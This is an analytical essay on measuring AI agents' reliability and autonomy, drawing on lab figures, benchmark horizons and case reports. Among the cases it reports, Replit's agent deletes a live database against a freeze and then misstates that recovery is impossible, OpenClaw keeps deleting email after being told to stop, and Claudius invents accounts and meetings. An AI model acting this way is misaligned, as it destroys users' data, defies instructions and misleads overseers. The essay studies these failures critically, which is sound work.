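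The researchers find agents useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. But in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop".

They also rarely handed over the open-ended part of the job. The September post sorted the agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of it. This is weak evidence that agents plan research badly, because deciding what to work on takes few words. But it does mean that OpenAI's heavy use of agents is little evidence of how well the agents would set the research agenda.

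Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although agents were automating parts of it. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

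These two figures are compatible. If an agent writes 190 lines of a change and an engineer corrects ten, AI has written 95% of the code, but the change still needed a person. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how well agents work alone. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that developers across Google review the AI-generated code, so the 75% also describes supervised use.

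*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

The 26% estimate relies on Claude's own judgement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. If that model's ratings are too high, so is the 26%, but the bias would have to have grown much larger since February to explain the rise.

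At Anthropic, software now does much of the supervising. One system checks agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. The first system looks for dangerous actions and would let a badly designed experiment through, so its low blocking rate doesn't mean that agents rarely make mistakes.

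### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

Naam uses records like these to criticize extrapolated time horizons. He compared OpenAI's and Google's internal results with METR time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

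Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but those compare the companies' agents with a horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated for the frontier on 1 September. The smaller ratios are fairer because they use estimates for each company's own model.

Even the smaller ratios depend on extrapolation. A ratio of 33 implies an 80% horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's model, while METR's estimate for the best public models in May was 1.5 hours. We can make a rougher comparison without the index by fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's October success rates. We treat the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. The results are as follows.

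| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, best public models, May | 12 hours | 1.5 hours |
| OpenAI's internal tasks, October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, METR's horizons are about five and a half times as long as OpenAI's internal ones at both success rates. If METR's horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months after May, the ratio would be about 14 by October. A curve through two points is a crude estimate, but the 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure of 12 minutes. So the gap is real, though probably smaller than a factor of 33.

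The two horizons measure different things, so METR's tests don't necessarily exaggerate what agents can do by the same factor. METR times people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code and work three times as fast, a task that counts as three hours at METR would count as one hour at OpenAI. That difference alone would reduce a ratio of five and a half to less than two.

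Some of the tasks researchers delegate may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. A researcher might ask an agent to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong, but a good benchmark contains only tasks that someone can complete. Suppose an agent has METR's May horizons and 15% of its requests are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, it must complete 94% of the possible ones, which it can do only on much shorter tasks. Its 80% horizon falls from 1.5 hours to 11 minutes, although its ability hasn't changed.

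Impossible requests could account for nearly all of the gap at 80%, but they can't fully explain OpenAI's results on longer tasks. The agent in this example would still complete about 61% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents completed 46%. The rest of the difference must arise because the real tasks are harder in some other way or because people step in for reasons that a benchmark doesn't include.

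METR's task instructions include everything the agent needs to know, but a researcher may realise halfway through a task that she wants a different dataset. If she tells the agent, the task no longer counts as unaided. A company deciding whether to leave agents unattended has a reason to trust the internal figures more, because its own requests will also be incomplete.

People also choose what to delegate, which can distort a success rate in either direction. Suppose the shop's agent gets 98% of simple refunds and 60% of disputed ones right, but the owner gives it only the simple ones, so its recorded success rate is 98%. A year later, a new agent gets 99% and 80% right, and the owner gives it equal numbers of both. The recorded rate falls to 89.5%, although the new agent is better at both kinds. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, the success rates understate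 the progress since March.

Naam's claim about the pace of progress needs the same caution. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Fitting METR's formula to the March rates gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, so it grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The same method gives almost no information about growth in the 80% horizon, because small changes in the rates change the estimate so much. If agents had completed 15% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in March instead of 13%, the estimated 80% horizon for that month would be 6 minutes instead of 13.

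### How long people leave agents alone

How long people let agents work is another measure of trust in them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. It measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

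Over three months, the 99.9th percentile length of these stretches nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Only one stretch in a thousand exceeds that percentile, and the median is far shorter. Like Mollick's nine-hour run, these stretches are measured in the agent's working time, so they aren't comparable with METR's horizons.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking for permission in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This makes sense if they watch for trouble instead of approving each action. Users who approve every command can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. A session with automatic approval may therefore still be supervised.

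Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's own staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If they had intervened less only because they had become careless, we would expect the success rate to fall. But the staff were also learning to use the tool, so the improvement wasn't all due to the models.

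Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could work more independently than people let them. Its main evidence is that the longest stretches grew smoothly as new models came out. If ability were the only limit, they should have jumped with each better model. The argument is reasonable, but updates to the harness and a changing group of users could also smooth out the jumps. The kind of work also affects how long the stretches are. When the longest ones later became slightly shorter, one explanation Anthropic considered was that people had returned from the holidays and replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work.

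A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so it is probably useful. But the report covers only interactive sessions, in which a person gives the instructions and can respond to the results, so it is evidence for supervised use.

Coding agents are not typical, however. *Measuring Agents in Production*, from December 2025, covers a wider range of industries, with 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners. Of the deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Practitioners said reliability was their greatest difficulty.

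The survey covers agents in use in 2025. Most of them must have used models that predate the November improvement Willison and Karpathy describe, so the share limited to ten steps may well be lower now. The survey also probably misses many failures, since companies tend to withdraw agents that don't work.

Many useful bounded tasks fit within the ten-step limit. The kettle refund, for example, takes about eight steps, from the first search to closing the ticket. The reliance on human evaluation is better evidence about unattended use than the step limit is, because companies with a clear automatic test of success would have had less reason to rely mainly on human judgement.

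Tight limits on an agent don't prove that it is incapable of more. The law may require a named bank employee to approve a loan, and a company may keep an approval step from its old process out of habit. Risk can also justify reviewing a very reliable agent's work. In the earlier example of the $5,000 camera, the clerk's check is worth its cost unless the agent makes fewer than about one mistake in 3,600 refunds.

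Long periods of unsupervised work are equally ambiguous evidence. A programmer can leave an agent alone for 45 minutes because she will run the tests afterwards and can discard the result. Records of what users chose therefore can't separate the agent's ability from the user's caution. To measure the effect of supervision, a company could randomly assign similar tasks to agents with different approval rules, then compare the errors and the time people spent.

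### From more code to more software

If agents are useful under supervision, the people who use them should get more done. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise.

This is encouraging, because careless use of agents should have caused a larger share of changes to be reversed. But the firm had told its developers to raise their output, and they could do so by splitting the same work into smaller changes. A constant share of twice as many changes also means twice as many reversals. And a change is reversed only if someone notices a fault and thinks it serious enough to undo the change, so poorly organised code could build up without affecting the figure.

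Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match the coding activity either.

The two increases can be consistent. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work needed for a release, and the other 64% is deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole process becomes about 1.3 times as fast, which would allow about 30% more releases. So agents could be excellent at coding and still have a modest effect on finished software, as long as people do the rest at the old speed.

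Some of the extra activity may also have little value. An agent that writes a feature, breaks it and repairs it produces more activity than one that gets it right the first time. Activity data doesn't show which of these happened, so releases are a better measure, and downloads are arguably better still. However, a useful program for a small business may never have many downloads.

OpenAI's November charts show a similar pattern in research. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that code per contributor rose about eightfold, while experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Experiments need computing power as well as code, so faster coding can't increase their number indefinitely. Researchers might also be running better experiments instead of more, which a count wouldn't show.

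The evidence on whether agents speed up AI research as a whole is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Grendel1209 objects that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a similar effect should be visible at OpenAI, and Google found no significant acceleration.

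Anthropic may use agents better, or METR may have credited agents with gains that came from elsewhere. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the assessment was not a controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR, which saw that evidence, thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

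## Case reports of long runs

Success rates from company records leave out what happened during each run. Reports of single runs supply that detail, but they can't establish a rate. One success proves that a result is possible, at least with that model, harness and budget, and one failure proves that a risk is real. If the only attempt succeeds, the true success rate could still be as low as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. People also mostly write up the runs that surprised them.

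Reports of successes also rarely include the number of failures. OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical results is an exception. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), the AI solved 372 major open problems, under 10% of those it received. It therefore failed on more than 3,300, and anyone who saw only the solutions would badly overestimate its chance of solving the next problem.

### A compiler in two weeks

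In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how he had 16 agents write a compiler for the C language from scratch. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini wanted to find the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, which was new at the time (February 2026). The goal was a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000.

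The harness was a loop that started a new session with an empty context whenever an agent finished one. No agent was in charge of the others. Each read the notes left by earlier sessions, claimed a task by writing a small text file, worked on its own copy of the code and merged the result into the shared version.

Carlini left the coding to the agents and put most of his effort into the tests. He collected existing test suites for compilers, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks to block such changes. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. He solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed to run, the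 fault was in the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could work on a different bug. The agents therefore had some human help, as the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) indicates.

The agents produced a compiler of 100,000 lines of code. It can build Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Even with all optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of building a program, were still buggy. For one step in starting Linux on x86 processors, it calls GCC because its own output is over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.

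Carlini works for the company that sells the model, but he published the code, so outsiders could inspect it. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

The shared code, notes and tests kept the project coherent for two weeks, although no single agent stayed coherent for that long. Even if all 16 agents ran day and night, the average session lasted under three hours. This is good evidence that a harness can join sessions of a few hours into a much longer piece of work.

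The project also ran into a limit near the end, when new features and fixes frequently broke parts that had worked. These regressions are a failure of coherence across the whole project, and they got worse as the code grew. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining defects but only partly succeeded.

He had given the same task to earlier models, and their results together are better evidence of progress than the single run. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Newer models would probably get further.

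The compiler is about the most favourable case for unattended bounded use. People have written C compilers for decades, so there are excellent tests and a finished product, GCC, to compare with. Few companies have such a reference for the product they want to build. Carlini warns that the checker has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem.

### Two results in theoretical computer science

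If someone writes a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, a program can verify every step, which is an even stricter check than a compiler performs on code. On 6 November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a question about quantum computers that had been open since the late 2000s. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the conjecture with a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most d switches adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the dial's reading when all of them are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. The conjecture says that if the reading varies by a reasonable amount, flipping some single switch changes it noticeably on average, however many switches there are.

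A quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" behaves like the dial, with the input bits as switches. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate it by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until the rest hardly matter. For yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer therefore can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs.

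The harness was a research system that the company had developed, running several copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The company then set the system to work on related problems, and while working on these it improved the result twice.

People chose the problem and examined the result. InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, names David Turturean as the project's leader and says that Jim Halverson also checked the proof and Phiala Shanahan examined the Lean version. Someone has to examine the Lean version because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file, not that this statement is the conjecture people care about.

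Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, gives an independent account in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He writes that experts have gone through the proof and understood it, and that four of them have already written an exposition. He doesn't know how much of the result is due to the harness and how much to the model.

The other result concerns minimum spanning trees. If a company wants to connect all its warehouses by cable and knows the price of each possible link, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. Computer scientists had wanted for decades to find one in linear time, meaning a number of operations proportional to the size of the network, without relying on random choices. The best known method had come extremely close. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that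 does it on 23 November 2026.

In a passage quoted in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the three authors credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort settings, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the model's argument carefully, simplified it and made it clearer. Other researchers are already building on it. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) adapts one of its techniques in an algorithm that needs fewer than 5.824 comparisons per link, compared with up to 944 in an earlier follow-up.

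The spanning-tree result is strong evidence that a model can have ideas that experts missed for decades. Because the quoted passage doesn't give the length of the run, and people did the checking and rewriting, the result is weak evidence about coherence over time.

The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is more informative. A long proof has to be consistent from beginning to end, and this one combines several lines of earlier work. But the system may have spent the three days making many short attempts and discarding most of them. A reliable checker makes wrong attempts easy to discard. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of being right, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct one, which Lean can identify. A company can use an agent this way for proofs and some programming, but not for issuing refunds.

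### Anthropic's office shop

Project Vend had a goal closer to ordinary business, which was to run a small shop at a profit. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put a Claude agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of the shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge, and the agent didn't know that they also acted as its wholesaler.

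Claudius lost money, and some of its mistakes were lapses of coherence. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced that it would end discount codes, including its 25% discount for Anthropic employees. Within days it was offering discounts again. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

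It recovered, but with a new false belief. Its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team, at which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended.

Claudius made other mistakes through poor judgement, while still keeping track of what it was doing. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. Employees also talked it into giving things away.

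Anthropic blamed many of these failures on a poor harness and on the model's training to be helpful, and made substantial changes for the next phase. The table is based on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025).

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Tools | Web search, email, notes, Slack, price changes | Also customer records, purchase costs, a web browser, payment links and reminders |
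| Agents | One shopkeeper | A shopkeeper, a "CEO" and a designer of merchandise |
| Quotes to customers | Often given without research | Given after checking prices and delivery times |
| Places | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York and London |
| Result | Lost money | Few weeks at a loss |

According to Anthropic, making Claudius follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The agent that designed merchandise also helped, probably because its job was clearly separate from the shopkeeper's.

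The CEO agent was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the CEO and the shopkeeper exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. Barres and colleagues found this weakness in AI reviewers.

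Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, so their separate effects are unknown. The employees who were its customers also grew tired of haggling.

Most of the remaining failures came from believing people too easily. An employee proposed a contract setting the January price of onions in advance, and both agents supported it until someone told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. After a report of theft, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee had become the company's real CEO, based on votes it had no evidence of.

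Reporters at the Wall Street Journal tested a similar machine in their newsroom. They manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporters were much more hostile than a normal shop's customers, but a few such people are enough to make a shop open to the public lose a lot of money.

Phase two supports the case for using agents under supervision. Claudius had to check with a person before making purchases, and Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human help, including to get them out of trouble with customers.

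### A shop with employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real store in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models. Luna leads several sub-agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. It also hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

In August, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy itself but then forgot it, and someone had to remind it, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. This is a clear lapse of coherence of the kind Asterisk described.

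Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that Luna warned the worker repeatedly before recommending dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey adds that the case illustrates how agents struggle to act without a direct prompt.

Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the store was losing money by September, though its employees were content. The losses are weak evidence against the agent, because many new shops lose money in their first months and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the store except to advertise Andon Labs. If that is right, the store's owners may care less about profit than an ordinary shopkeeper.

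### Deleted data and wasted work

The best-known failure of a coding agent happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. More than a week into the project, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. After the deletion, the agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

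Two lapses of coherence contributed. The agent acted against a standing instruction, and it was wrong about whether a backup would work. It later wrote that it had panicked, but a model's account of its own reasons is poor evidence of what happened.

The deletion also required a permission that the agent should never have had, which was to write to the live database while it was still developing the application. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. In the earlier calculation, this change lowers L, the loss from an error, but leaves the error rate q unchanged because it doesn't make the agent any more coherent.

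An incident from February 2026 shows more clearly how an agent can lose an instruction. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest messages to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the history, and by her account the summary left out the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting messages. It kept going when she told it to stop from her phone, so she ran to her computer to stop it.

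The fault lies as much with the harness as with the model, which could hardly follow an instruction that was no longer in its context. Permissions mattered again, because losing the instruction would have done no damage if the email tool had required Yue to confirm each deletion. An important limit is safer in ordinary code, which compaction can't remove, than in a message to the agent.

In a similar but harmless accident in Carlini's compiler project, an agent trying to stop a program instead stopped the loop that was running the agent itself. Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code, so the mistake could not affect the rest of his computer. Carlini had turned off the usual requests for permission, and he advises anyone who copies his method to use a container too.

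Containers and backups limit the damage from lapses, but an agent can also be coherent and competent throughout a run and still do harm.

A long run may also do no damage and achieve nothing. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, let GPT-6 Astra run a "software factory" over a weekend in September 2026. His goal, he writes in *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026), was a version of the Python programming language with a different approach to threads and variable scope. The harness provided a folder for notes, and Ronacher deliberately let the model manage its own context, start sub-agents and decide how to organise the work. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, the model had written a lot of code but delivered "absolutely nothing of value".

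Ronacher found the model impressive in other ways, including its persistence. His account doesn't establish that the agents lost track of their goal, since they may have pursued it steadily in a useless direction.

The contrast with the compiler is useful, although the two projects differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. Ronacher used a newer model and about twice as many tokens, and his agents also kept notes and divided up the work. Carlini's agents could check their work against test suites and GCC, but no test suite exists for the future version of Python that Ronacher's agents were working on.
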